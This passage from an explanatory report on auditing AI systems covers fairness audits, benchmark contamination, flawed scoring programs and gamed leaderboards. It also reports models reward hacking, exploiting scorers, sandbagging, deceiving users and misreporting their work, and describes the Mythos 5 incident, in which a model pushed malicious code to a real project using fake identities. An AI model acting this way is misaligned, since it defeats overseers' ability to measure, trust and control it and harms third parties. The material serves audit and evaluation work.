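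To make a cheating company falsify more answers, the researchers propose using private information retrieval, a cryptographic technique that lets someone look up a database entry without revealing which one. The company first answers a large set of candidate questions and commits to the answers, so that it can't change them later. The auditor then retrieves a random selection. Since the company doesn't know which answers the auditor will read, it can't falsify only those. Each lookup takes between about a millisecond and four seconds, depending on the size of the database.

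The table compares this with an ordinary audit of the same size for a company that wants to hide half of its parity gap. The detection rates assume 50 planted questions and come from the formulas, not from audits of real companies.

| Data and groups compared | Answers changed: ordinary audit | Answers changed: hidden audit | Detected: ordinary audit | Detected: hidden audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
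| Credit-card defaults, by gender | 38 | 152 | 20% | 36% |
| Criminal reoffending, by race | 39 | 156 | 68% | 90% |
| Hate speech, by language | 7 | 26 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The rates in the last row are low because one language group makes up only about 8% of the cases, so a company can close the gap with very few changes.

The rates for hidden audits are probably too optimistic. The theorem gives a number of changes that is enough for a company to pass with high probability, but fewer might be enough. In the credit-card example, about 75 changes would bring the gap in the candidate set down to the limit and give the company roughly an even chance of passing. That is 0.56% of the 13,500 candidate answers, the same share as 38 out of 6,750 in the ordinary audit, so the planted questions would be no more likely to expose the company than they are there. The hidden audit therefore mainly deters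 companies that want to be fairly sure of passing. It also doesn't cover people outside the candidate set, so the set needs to resemble the system's real users.

### Unannounced queries, records and proofs

The cheapest second source is the unannounced query, in which an auditor uses the public service as an ordinary customer would, from accounts that don't identify the auditor. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues write that regulatory practice requires auditors to notify platforms before an audit, which gives a company time to prepare. Even without knowing who is asking, a company can prepare for predictable questions, such as the popular searches in Japan, so an auditor should vary the questions and use some only once. Unannounced queries are harder with systems such as loan models, where applicants have to prove their identity, and the auditor may need volunteers who share the real decisions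 they received.

Volunteers can also help an auditor check that a company's records are complete. An auditor can use the log of past decisions to measure the gap among real customers, but only if nothing is missing from it. Suppose a bank has removed 5% of its decisions from the log. If the auditor collects decision letters from 60 randomly chosen customers and looks for each one in the log, at least one will be missing about 95% of the time. A sample of volunteers is less reliable, since people with complaints may be more willing to take part.

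Getting access may be difficult even where the law requires it. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook, Instagram and TikTok did not give researchers enough data, according to Diena.lt's *Europos Komisija*, a Lithuanian news report. Godinot and colleagues cite the Commission's €120 million fine against X in 2025 as an example of a platform not providing access.

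Cryptography could let an auditor check, without seeing the model, that everyone's answers came from the same one. The company would publish a commitment, a digital fingerprint that ties it to one model without revealing that model. Each answer would come with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the committed model produced the answer and reveals nothing else about the model. Godinot and colleagues describe several such systems, including one that certifies fairness on the data a model receives in use. These systems need the company's cooperation and can require a lot of computing. Secure hardware is an alternative, but the auditor has to trust its manufacturer.

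The proofs must cover the answers users receive as well as those the auditor receives. If a bank proves only that a certain model answered the auditor, it can still use another for its customers. Customers, or an auditor posing as one, would have to check that the answers they receive match the same published fingerprint. Even then, a proof about the model doesn't cover what happens to its answers afterwards, so a bank whose staff overrule the model more often for women could pass every cryptographic check.

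## Checking that a benchmark score reflects the property it stands for

An auditor can test the same system people use and still learn little if the test measures the wrong thing. Most tests of AI models are benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Companies publish benchmark scores with each new model and use them as evidence of safety. A high score is reassuring on a safety benchmark, such as a refusal test, while a low score can be reassuring on a capability benchmark. Lawrence Chan of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, explained in Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* that a model failing a biology quiz seems unlikely to help anyone make a bioweapon.

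The direction of a score's error matters because a programming test that rejects correct answers makes a model look less capable, and so less dangerous, than it is. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that programming test scores inform the company's release decisions, and that flawed tests can misrepresent a safety case, the argument that a model is safe enough to release.

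### Leaked test items

Models learn from huge amounts of public text, which may include a test's questions and answers. Researchers call this contamination, and it can happen unintentionally. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a search for contamination in SWE-bench Verified, at the time a standard test of programming skill. The test consists of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A model reads the problem description and the code, then writes a fix, which must pass tests the model can't see. The original programmers' fixes are public.

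OpenAI had its GPT-5 model question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem for 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Google's model recited one problem and its fix when given only the problem's ID. This is good evidence that the problems had leaked, but OpenAI doesn't report how many of the 500 were affected or how many points the leak added to scores.

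An examiner can estimate how well a benchmark score reflects the property it stands for by writing a new version of the test and keeping it private. The examiner can then compare the scores of systems tuned to the original test with those of systems that finished training before it was published.

| Systems | Original test | Fresh version | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned | 85% | 55% | 30 points |
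| Untuned | 70% | 65% | 5 points |

The untuned systems' 5-point drop suggests that the fresh version is slightly harder. If the added difficulty also lowered the tuned systems' scores by 5 points, the other 25 points of their drop may reflect targeting of the original benchmark.

The most important assumption behind this estimate is that the fresh version is harder for both groups to the same extent. If it contains more chemistry and the tuned systems are weak at chemistry, part of the 25 points has nothing to do with targeting. The estimate also assumes that the untuned systems haven't seen the original items and that no system has seen the fresh ones; otherwise the true effect is probably larger than 25. Every system needs the same tools and number of attempts on both versions. More questions make the estimate more precise. With one system in each group and 200 questions per version, chance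 alone gives it a margin of about 12 points either way, compared with about 6 for 1,000 questions. Even a precise estimate would not show whether the company trained on the test deliberately.

Rewording old items takes less work than writing new ones. An examiner can change the names, the numbers and the order of the options without making a question harder. A model that has learned the skill should score about as well as before, while one that has memorised the text should score worse. But a company can train on paraphrases too, so a steady score on reworded items is less reassuring than one on new items.

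Private tests also require people to trust whoever runs them. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) discusses the risks of evaluators hiding some or all of their procedure. A private version may weight abilities differently from the public one, as in the simulated market of AI developers.

Training a model on data from a benchmark can raise its score on that benchmark's prompts without raising its score on a different test. On the website Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, visitors ask a question and vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers, and the site ranks models by these votes. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, trained three copies of one model, taking none, 30% or 70% of the training examples from Arena. On 500 difficult prompts from the site, the copies beat a rival model 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the time, respectively. On MMLU, a multiple-choice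 test of general knowledge, they scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%.

The 26-point gain on Arena's prompts therefore didn't improve general knowledge. Some of it could still be real improvement in conversation, which MMLU doesn't measure. Arena objects that an AI judge scored the 500 prompts, so the experiment doesn't show that a model would rise on a leaderboard where people vote.

### Tuning to the judges

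A company can also train a model to please whoever grades it. In April 2025, Meta's entry on the Arena leaderboard was an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model. The leaderboard's operator said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised this version to appeal to human voters (quoted in Willison, 2025). The operator released more than 2,000 of the head-to-head results for public review and added the publicly downloadable version of the model.

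The first check is whether the judges see the same model people will get. The second is to have other judges grade a sample of the same answers for something more specific, such as factual accuracy, without knowing which model wrote them. If a new version wins many more votes but makes as many factual errors as the old one, the gain may come from its style. AI judges need this check too, because some answers can manipulate them into giving a higher grade.

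### Reporting only the best attempt

*The Leaderboard Illusion* also started a dispute about selective reporting. Arena let companies test unreleased models under anonymous labels and published a score only for the version a company released. The researchers found 27 private versions from Meta in the period before Llama 4's release, and 10 from Google between January and March 2025. They disclose a stake in the matter, since several of them work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and submitted private versions of its own for the study.

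If the scores of equally good versions follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the highest of 10 scores will be too high by 1.54σ on average, the highest of 20 by 1.87σ, and the highest of 50 by 2.25σ.

The two sides disagree mainly about the size of the spread, σ. The study gives two inconsistent results for its simulation: a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions, which implies a σ of about 65 points, and a gain of about 50 points from 20 versions, which implies a σ of about 27. Arena replies that the researchers chose the spread arbitrarily. It puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which implies a σ of about 5.

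The researchers also submitted two identical copies of a model to the real leaderboard. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Arena points out that the gap is within the margin of error, and a gap that large would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. But the same margin of error implies that chance alone gives scores a standard deviation of about 11 points, so a company that submitted ten identical copies could expect its best score to be about 17 points too high. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Some of that gap may be a real difference in quality, and Arena considers it a good thing if testing helps companies find their best model.

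New votes can correct a score inflated by luck. If the score rests on 2,000 votes and the site adds 2,000 more after release, the inflation falls by about half. Using only the new votes removes it. However, new votes don't show how many other versions the company tried. The software developer Simon Willison criticised Arena's first responses for not addressing this, since unpublished scores give companies a reason to game the system.

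Arena has since changed some of its rules. According to LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, Arena has kept a public list of retired models since June 2025. The April 2026 version, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, treats a score based on pre-release votes as preliminary until there are enough fresh votes. It also requires a company that offers a model on the site before its general release to confirm in writing that it will release the identical model, and Arena removes the model if it differs. The later *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* keeps these rules and still lets companies test several private versions, with Arena sharing the results only with the company.

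Secret attempts would seriously weaken a compliance test. A model with a 5% chance of passing by luck on each attempt has about a 40% chance of passing at least once in 10 independent attempts, and about a 75% chance in 27. Singh, Nan and colleagues recommend that Arena publish every score permanently and limit each company to, for example, three versions at a time. A regulator could similarly require a full list of attempts. The evaluator should keep the list, because a company could leave out its failures. This requirement works only for tests that the evaluator controls, since a company can run a public benchmark privately as often as it likes.

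### Flaws in the scoring program

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and recommended that other developers do the same. Its reasons were contamination and an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

That percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose to audit problems that a model kept failing. The 82 flawed problems are 16.4% of the full 500, and there may be more among those it didn't audit. Most of the flaws made scores too low. In 49 problems, the tests required the fix to be written in a particular way, such as with a function name that the description never mentioned. In another 26, they checked for features that the description didn't specify.

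If all 82 problems required inside knowledge, a model without it could score at most 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%. OpenAI first noticed signs of contamination when its GPT-5.2 model solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. An examiner could deliberately include a few problems that nobody can solve from the description alone, and investigate any model that solves them.

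OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew that advice too. An automated filter flagged 286 of its 731 public tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of all 731), while human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). Nobody reviewed the other 445 tasks as closely, so the true figure could be higher. The engineers judged that the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks was tests that checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. The agents judged this to be the main problem in 4.1%.

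Some scoring programs give full marks even when no task has been solved. In April 2026, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, reported on an AI agent (a system that carries out a series of steps with software tools) that they had built to exploit benchmarks instead of doing the tasks. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that, without solving a single task, the agent scored 100% on five of eight agent benchmarks, roughly 100% on a sixth, about 98% on GAIA and 73% on OSWorld.

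*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the team's scanner, BenchJack, and its results on ten benchmarks of 17 to 5,030 tasks each. BenchJack first works out how a benchmark runs and scores its tasks. It then looks for eight common kinds of flaw and tries to demonstrate them by getting a high score from the official scoring program, using only information and actions available to a model during the test. It found 219 flaws and achieved near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks. The most damaging flaws were often that a benchmark didn't keep the tested agent separate from the scoring or didn't protect results the agent could alter.

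Repairs helped only where the basic design was sound. When another AI agent patched the flaws, most of the original exploits stopped working, but BenchJack found new ones. After one round of patches, the share of tasks it could exploit fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. Two more rounds brought that share below 10% on all four and to zero on two of them, though BenchJack may have missed some exploits. The other benchmarks need a new design that keeps the agent being tested away from the scoring.

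These results show what a high score could conceal, but they don't show that published scores are false. Some published scores have been inflated, though. IQuest-Coder-V1's developers claimed 81.4% on SWE-bench, but the model had found about a quarter of its correct answers in the projects' own histories. Without those answers, its score would have been about 61%. Models sometimes take such shortcuts without being asked to.

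The best check is to have people review tasks that the model passed. Reviewing only the failures, as in the audit of SWE-bench Verified, will mostly find tests that are too strict. Suppose a model passes 80% of its tasks, and a reviewer finds that 12 of 100 randomly chosen passes are not real solutions. The corrected score is 80% × 0.88 = 70.4%. If the reviewer instead found that all 100 were real, up to about 3% of the model's passes could still be false.

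AI tools make a first inspection cheap. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) reports that an automated audit of 50 bioinformatics tasks cost less than $15. On one set of tasks, the tool found 83.3% of the problems experts had identified. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026), Wang, Bianchi and colleagues used a similar tool on 168 benchmarks and found critical issues in more than a quarter of the tasks they evaluated.

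An examiner should also calculate the score of a system that always gives the same answer. R-Judge is a safety benchmark in which a model reads 571 records of AI agents' actions and labels each one safe or unsafe. Its main score is F1, which combines precision (the share of "unsafe" labels that are right) with recall (the share of unsafe records the model finds). Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a system that labels everything unsafe has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1, so

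F1 = 2 × 0.527 × 1 / (0.527 + 1) = 0.690.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found that a system that always gives the same answer beats five of the 21 real models they tested. Balanced accuracy is a better score for this purpose. It averages the share of safe records and the share of unsafe records that a model labels correctly, so a system that always gives the same answer gets only 0.5.

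### Safety scores that track general ability

A safety benchmark can have secure items and a sound scoring program but mostly measure how capable a model is. A company could then train a larger model and present the higher score as progress on safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, proposed a way to check for this:

1. Collect many models' scores on a range of capability tests.
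2. Combine them into one capability score per model, weighted to capture as much of the difference between models as possible.
3. Rank the models by capability and by safety score, and calculate how closely the two rankings agree. The correlation is 1 if they are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

Ren and colleagues found that scores on MT-Bench, a test of how well a model's answers match human preferences, had a correlation of 0.79 with general capability. The correlation for Chatbot Arena was 0.62. They regard anything below 0.4 as low. Capability tests correlated with one another at about 0.68 on average, so MT-Bench behaved much like another capability test.

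In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in BBQ, a benchmark meant to measure social bias. They compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that models' rankings by BBQ accuracy agreed more closely with their rankings on reasoning tests than with those on other bias tests. Yet BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model.

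A safety test whose scores correlate highly with capability may still be useful, because more capable models may be safer in some respects. But the company needs other evidence that its safety work made a difference. For example, it can compare its model with others of similar ability. If those models average 88% on the safety test and the company's model scores 90%, its safety work may explain at most 2 points, unless the other companies did similar work.

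Some benchmark scores are almost unrelated to general capability. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how inclined models are to take dangerous actions, found a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and general capability. But as Ren and colleagues warn, a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good, since a test scored by coin flips would have one too.

Safety tests also disagree with one another. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed 134 models on eight safety benchmarks and found three separate abilities. One was strictness. Models that refused harmful requests more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often, so an examiner should include both kinds of request in a refusal test.

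Estimating these correlations reliably takes many models. Wang, Han and colleagues found an apparent trade-off between two safety benchmarks across seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation was 0.02 across 18 models. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 or at most −0.5. The correlation also depends on which score is used. On R-Judge, balanced accuracy had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU, but the share of safe records labelled correctly had a correlation of only 0.16.

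### What safety benchmarks can support in law

The European Commission considers benchmarks and evaluations, among other criteria in Annex XIII of the AI Act, when it decides whether a model below the compute threshold poses systemic risk. In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Vanschoren (2025) concludes that safety benchmarks can be one input to this decision, alongside capability tests and a model's reach. The study is an outside expert's opinion, not the Commission's position, and it relies on the third draft of the EU's code of practice for such models.

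Vanschoren argues that no single score is enough. A capable model may be safe, while a less capable one may be unusually willing to help with a cyberattack. Safety benchmarks can identify such a model because they test for harmful behaviour directly. But fixed questions can miss dangers that nobody foresaw, so regulators also need experts who try to provoke harmful behaviour, and monitoring after release. A bad result is therefore stronger legal evidence than a good one. A model that repeatedly gives usable instructions for an attack has shown the harmful behaviour, but one that refuses every question in the benchmark may still answer a question that isn't in it.

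The study recommends standard procedures and protection against both gaming and deliberate underperformance. AILuminate, a benchmark covering 12 kinds of hazard, already mixes public and private prompts for this reason. Vanschoren also suggests that regulators should probably update safety benchmarks every six months, the interval experts have recommended for capability benchmarks.

To save money, the study proposes starting with cheap tests of general capability, manipulation and loss of control. Only models that exceeded a capability threshold, raised a red flag or were meant for high-risk uses would go on to more expensive tests of specific dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. This is sensible if capability is a good guide to danger, but the study warns that it often isn't, so dangerous models could be exempted. A company could also avoid the expensive tests by making its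 model underperform on the cheap ones. A regulator could reduce both risks by running the full tests on a random sample of exempted models.

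## Checking whether the AI model itself is gaming the test

A model can distort its own test result even when the test items are sound and the company is honest. For example, a programming agent may pass a test by writing code that recognizes the test's inputs and returns the expected answers without solving the problem. Researchers call this cheating, though the term does not imply intent.

### How training rewards the shortcut

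Developers train many models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes the kinds of attempts that earn rewards more likely. A program often checks the result and gives the reward. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* credits this method with many of AI's recent gains in reasoning, but says it can teach models to find a hidden answer key or copy a competitor's work.

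Suppose a model can solve 20% of its training tasks honestly, while a shortcut passes the check 90% of the time. At first the model takes the shortcut in only 1% of attempts. In 10,000 attempts, the 9,900 honest ones earn 1,980 rewards and the 100 shortcuts earn 90, so shortcuts make up 4.3% of the rewarded attempts. If each round of training makes the model's next attempts resemble the ones that earned rewards, then

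new odds of a shortcut = old odds × (90/20) = old odds × 4.5.

Over five rounds, the share of shortcuts grows from 1% to 4%, 17%, 48%, 81% and finally 95%. The pass rate rises from 21% to 86%, although the model has become no better at the task. Real training is less regular, and a model that learns to solve the tasks honestly benefits less from the shortcut. But a developer who watches only the pass rate can't tell whether it is rising because the model is getting better at the tasks or because it is taking the shortcut more often.

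A model that learns to cheat may also misbehave in other ways. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes an Anthropic experiment in which researchers gave a model hints about how to manipulate its rewards and then trained it on real programming tasks. The model learned to cheat, but it also began to deceive users and tried to sabotage code for the safety study. Strictly forbidding cheating in the training instructions made this wider misbehaviour worse, while allowing cheating greatly reduced it. Anthropic's explanation is that a model with permission to cheat doesn't learn to connect cheating with deceit. A regulator who required developers to forbid cheating in every training prompt might therefore do harm.

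### Three behaviours and what can be mistaken for them

The clearest evidence of reward hacking is a pass on a task that no honest attempt could pass. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a post by Hamin and Edelman for NIST, the US standards agency, reports that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built "impossible" versions of common benchmarks. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more. For ordinary tasks, *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three detection methods: extra tests the model hadn't seen, an AI judge that read the code, and a check for edited test files. The AI judge was highly effective in clear cases, and the unseen tests added little.

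An honest mistake can look like reward hacking. A programmer who misunderstands a problem may write a general formula that happens to fit the visible tests and fails the others. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, counted such formulas as honest. In Vaid's first experiment, about 22% of the submissions that an automatic detector flagged were not cheating, so the flagged submissions needed a second reading.

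A model's ability to recognise a test matters when it makes the model behave better. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, Anthropic's 2025 model remarked on being tested, or refused to continue for that reason, about 13% of the time. Anthropic then suppressed the patterns inside the model that seemed to represent fake or suspicious situations. The model mentioned tests much less often, and in some cases misbehaved more. This experiment is better evidence than the remarks alone, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

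It does not show that the model was trying to fool anyone. Anthropic suspected that recognising a test made the model more attentive to its ethical principles. Even with the patterns suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so some of its improvement was real.

Deliberate underperformance, called sandbagging, is a concern in tests of dangerous abilities because a low score can spare a model from restrictions. One sign is a score worse than guessing. On 100 questions with four options each, a model that guesses will get about 25 right, and will get 12 or fewer only about once in 1,000 tests. A model that scores 12 probably knows many of the answers and is avoiding them, unless the examiner used the wrong answer key. A model that underperforms more carefully will stay above 25, so the examiner has to check whether its score jumps when a high result no longer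 has consequences.

Most low scores have more ordinary causes. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found that raising the limit on how much computing an agent may use changes its measured ability, so a tight limit can make a capable model look weak. Refusals can have the same effect. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants. They confirmed no case of sabotage, but two Claude models often refused to take part in the research. If a scoring program counted each refusal as a failure, a reader could mistake open refusal for hidden sabotage. An examiner should therefore count refusals separately and repeat any test that gives a suspiciously low score, using more computing and better tools.

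### Cheating rates in late 2026

Two public trackers publish cheating rates for current models. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, runs CheatBench, which records how often agents take shortcuts towards their goals. The security company Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker on 1 December 2026 with 17 benchmarks, including one for reward hacking. The table gives CheatBench figures from IT Brew and Gray Swan figures from Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. A dash means the article gives no figure.

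| Model | CheatBench | Gray Swan |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | – | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | – | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 11% | 4.1% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | 39% | – |
| Grok (xAI) | 78% | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) |
| Gemini (Google) | 75% | 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
| DeepSeek | 75% | – |

The gap between the best and worst models is far too large to be chance, but the small differences among the top models mean much less. IT Brew does not report how many tasks CheatBench has, so readers can't calculate a margin of error. Gray Swan used 25 scenarios. Since 0.8% of 25 is a fifth of a scenario, the percentage must come from repeated runs or partial scoring. Repeated runs of one scenario are a poor substitute for more scenarios. A model that cheats in every run of one scenario and never in the other 24 gets the same 4% score as a model that cheats in 4%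 of the runs of every scenario. A model that never cheated in 25 randomly chosen scenarios might still cheat in up to about 11% of scenarios of that kind.

Even a low cheating rate can matter once an agent is deployed. Gray Swan, quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, argues that developers should aim for a rate very close to zero because agents meet opportunities to cheat many times a day. An agent that meets 100 a day and cheats in 0.8% of them has about a 55% chance of cheating at least once that day. At a rate of 62.8%, it would cheat about 63 times that day.

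Gray Swan also does private evaluations for AI companies and developed 12 of the tracker's benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models the tracker ranks. Gray Swan (2026) responds that it pays for its public evaluations itself, keeps full editorial control and publishes its conflict-of-interest policy. The results show no obvious favouritism towards Nvidia. Nvidia's open-weight models, which anyone can download, were among the worst for reward hacking, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

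### Why two tests can disagree about one model

Claude Opus 5.5's cheating rate was 11% on CheatBench and 4.1% on Gray Swan's benchmark. Both figures could be right, because the benchmarks may count different things as cheating and offer different opportunities for it. Mantas Mazeika, a researcher on CheatBench, told IT Brew that a plain instruction such as "Do your own work" can sometimes limit cheating, so measured rates may be lower on tests that include one.

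A test's difficulty can change which of two models appears to cheat more. Suppose models cheat only on tasks they can't solve. Model A solves 90% of an easy test and 20% of a hard one, and cheats on 30% of the tasks it can't solve. Model B solves 60% of the easy test and 50% of the hard one, and cheats on 20% of the tasks it can't solve. Model A then cheats less than Model B on the easy test (3% of all tasks versus 8%) but more on the hard one (24% versus 10%).

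| | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% × 0.3 = 3% | 80% × 0.3 = 24% |
| Model B | 40% × 0.2 = 8% | 50% × 0.2 = 10% |

Model A looks more honest on the easy test and much less honest on the hard one, though neither model has changed. A weak model can also get a low rate because it fails to carry out the cheat. On the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, May 2026), rates for 13 models ranged from 0% to only 13.9%. Its tasks offered shortcuts such as skipping a verification step, and the models were older, so the narrower range is weak evidence about the models on Gray Swan's list.

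Results can differ more sharply between tests of related behaviours. Gray Swan's announcement lists GPT-6 Astra among the models with the lowest rates of reward hacking. But in September, AISI reported that in simulations the same model carried out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models had. A regulator should not rely on a reward-hacking score to judge whether an agent will stay within its permissions.

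### Changing only the apparent realism

Paired testing is a more direct way to find out whether a model behaves differently when a task looks like a test. The examiner gives the model the same task twice and changes only how real the situation seems, or only what is at stake. For example, an email address might end in "example.com" in one version and look like a real company's in the other.

Suppose an examiner runs 200 such pairs. The model misbehaves in both versions in 10 pairs, only in the realistic version in 40, only in the test-like version in 10, and in neither version in 140. It therefore misbehaves 25% of the time when the task looks real and 10% of the time when it looks like a test. If realism made no difference, the 50 pairs with different outcomes should split about evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 40 to 10 would happen less than once in 10,000 repeats of the experiment.

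Models often respond differently to the same prompt, so the examiner should also run some identical pairs, and some in which only an irrelevant detail changes. The change in realism must not change the right answer. A model that attacks a practice server in a security exercise but not a hospital's server is behaving well, because only the first attack is acceptable. The realistic version is also hard to make convincing. When AISI placed an open-source agent in a closed test environment, the agent worked out the institute's name despite countermeasures.

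The most revealing recent example began with an accident in July 2026, while AISI was testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model had open internet access, and AISI's *Incident Report* explains that some safety filters were switched off. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the model had to retrieve protected information from a simulated network. After its first attempts failed, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. The attack did not succeed.

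Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the situation in simulations for AISI (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the exercise. If that belief had caused the attacks, telling the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test should have reduced them, but the attack rate did not fall. When the researchers asked the model directly, it often said that an attack would harm real people, yet it frequently attacked in the same situations. They found similar results in models from other companies.

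The attack rate may have stayed the same because the model gave little weight to whether the target was real, or because it didn't believe what it was told. Disbelief would have been correct in the replays, where the targets were simulated. The model's direct answers are evidence against disbelief, though a model may treat a question about harm differently from a task it is trying to finish. Either way, "it thought it was a simulation" is a weak excuse for the original attack, since the same reasoning appeared when the target was real. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that examiners treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated.

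When Anthropic ran its own replays from one point in the original transcript, Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of them, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. These figures help compare models, but they don't estimate how often Mythos 5 would attack in ordinary work, because the replays began from a point that had already led to an attack. Newer Claude models also attacked less and remarked more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or test recognition explains the improvement. A lower attack rate in a recognisable test is consistent with both explanations.

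### Comparing what a model reports with what it did

Asking the model is a poor way to check for gaming. In July, AISI reported that all five OpenAI and Anthropic models in its hacking tests had tried to cheat. When asked about it afterwards, the models called their conduct wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

*The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) measured the difference between what models agree to do and what they do. In a typical session, the user asks the model to open 50 files one at a time, without scripts or helpers. The software that runs the model records every action in a log the model can't rewrite. The compliance gap is the share of sessions in which the model agrees to follow the procedure minus the share in which it does follow the procedure. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed in all ten sessions and followed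 the procedure in none, a gap of 100 percentage points.

The study covers 2,031 sessions in 13 experiments. With ordinary instructions, none of six models followed the procedure in any of 60 sessions. All six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are now old, so this result is weak evidence about current models. The differences between tasks are more informative. Models complied 97% of the time when asked to keep an audit trail, but only 4% when asked to mask private data. When Shin removed the tools that let a model hand over the work in bulk, compliance with the file-reading instruction rose from 0% to about 75%. Removing such tools may therefore be a better safeguard than giving firmer instructions.

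Shin argues that nobody can detect the gap from the model's text alone, and supports this with a theorem from information theory. Let B be what the model did, T the text it wrote, and J any judgement that a reader forms from the text. Then

I(B; J) ≤ I(B; T),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. If a model writes the same report whether or not it followed the procedure, the right-hand side is zero and readers can only guess. But the inequality sets a ceiling without showing that the ceiling is zero. A model that writes "I summarised all 50 files in one step" has given itself away.

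The human evidence is also weaker than it looks. Nine people who read only the text correctly identified none of 15 compliant sessions, and they agreed with one another only slightly more than they would have by chance. But a reader who marked every session as non-compliant would also get all 15 wrong, while catching every real violation. The practical advice doesn't depend on the theorem. An auditor should compare the model's report with the log from the system that runs the model. Planting errors in the document also helps, because a summary that misses an obvious mistake on page 30 suggests that the model never read that page.

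A logged mismatch is not always a serious failure. If the user only wanted a good summary, a model that reads the files in bulk may have served the purpose well. In an audit, the procedure is often part of the purpose. A model can also follow a procedure exactly and produce nothing useful. *Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance* (de la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González, 2026) tested an older model, Llama 3.1 70B, on 300 invented banking cases under a written policy that let it refer difficult ones to a human. In 27% of its referrals, the model gave the reviewer no useful information, though each one looked compliant. The model referred so few cases that this percentage is very uncertain. Fixed rules outside the model cut the share to 7%, but mainly because the rules filled in a template that scored perfectly by design. The explanations the model still wrote itself were no better.

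### Cheating that spreads between agents

Companies increasingly use agents in teams, and testing an agent alone may not predict how it will behave in a team. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round. Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade working around the tests and told the agent to stop and explain if it couldn't complete the task. In team experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' earlier code, usually labeled "accepted" or "rejected".

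The table shows results for OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, the model used in most of the experiments. The rows come from different experiments, so small differences between them mean little.

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only its own task | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% (59 of 172) |
| A teammate's cheat labelled "accepted" | 94% |

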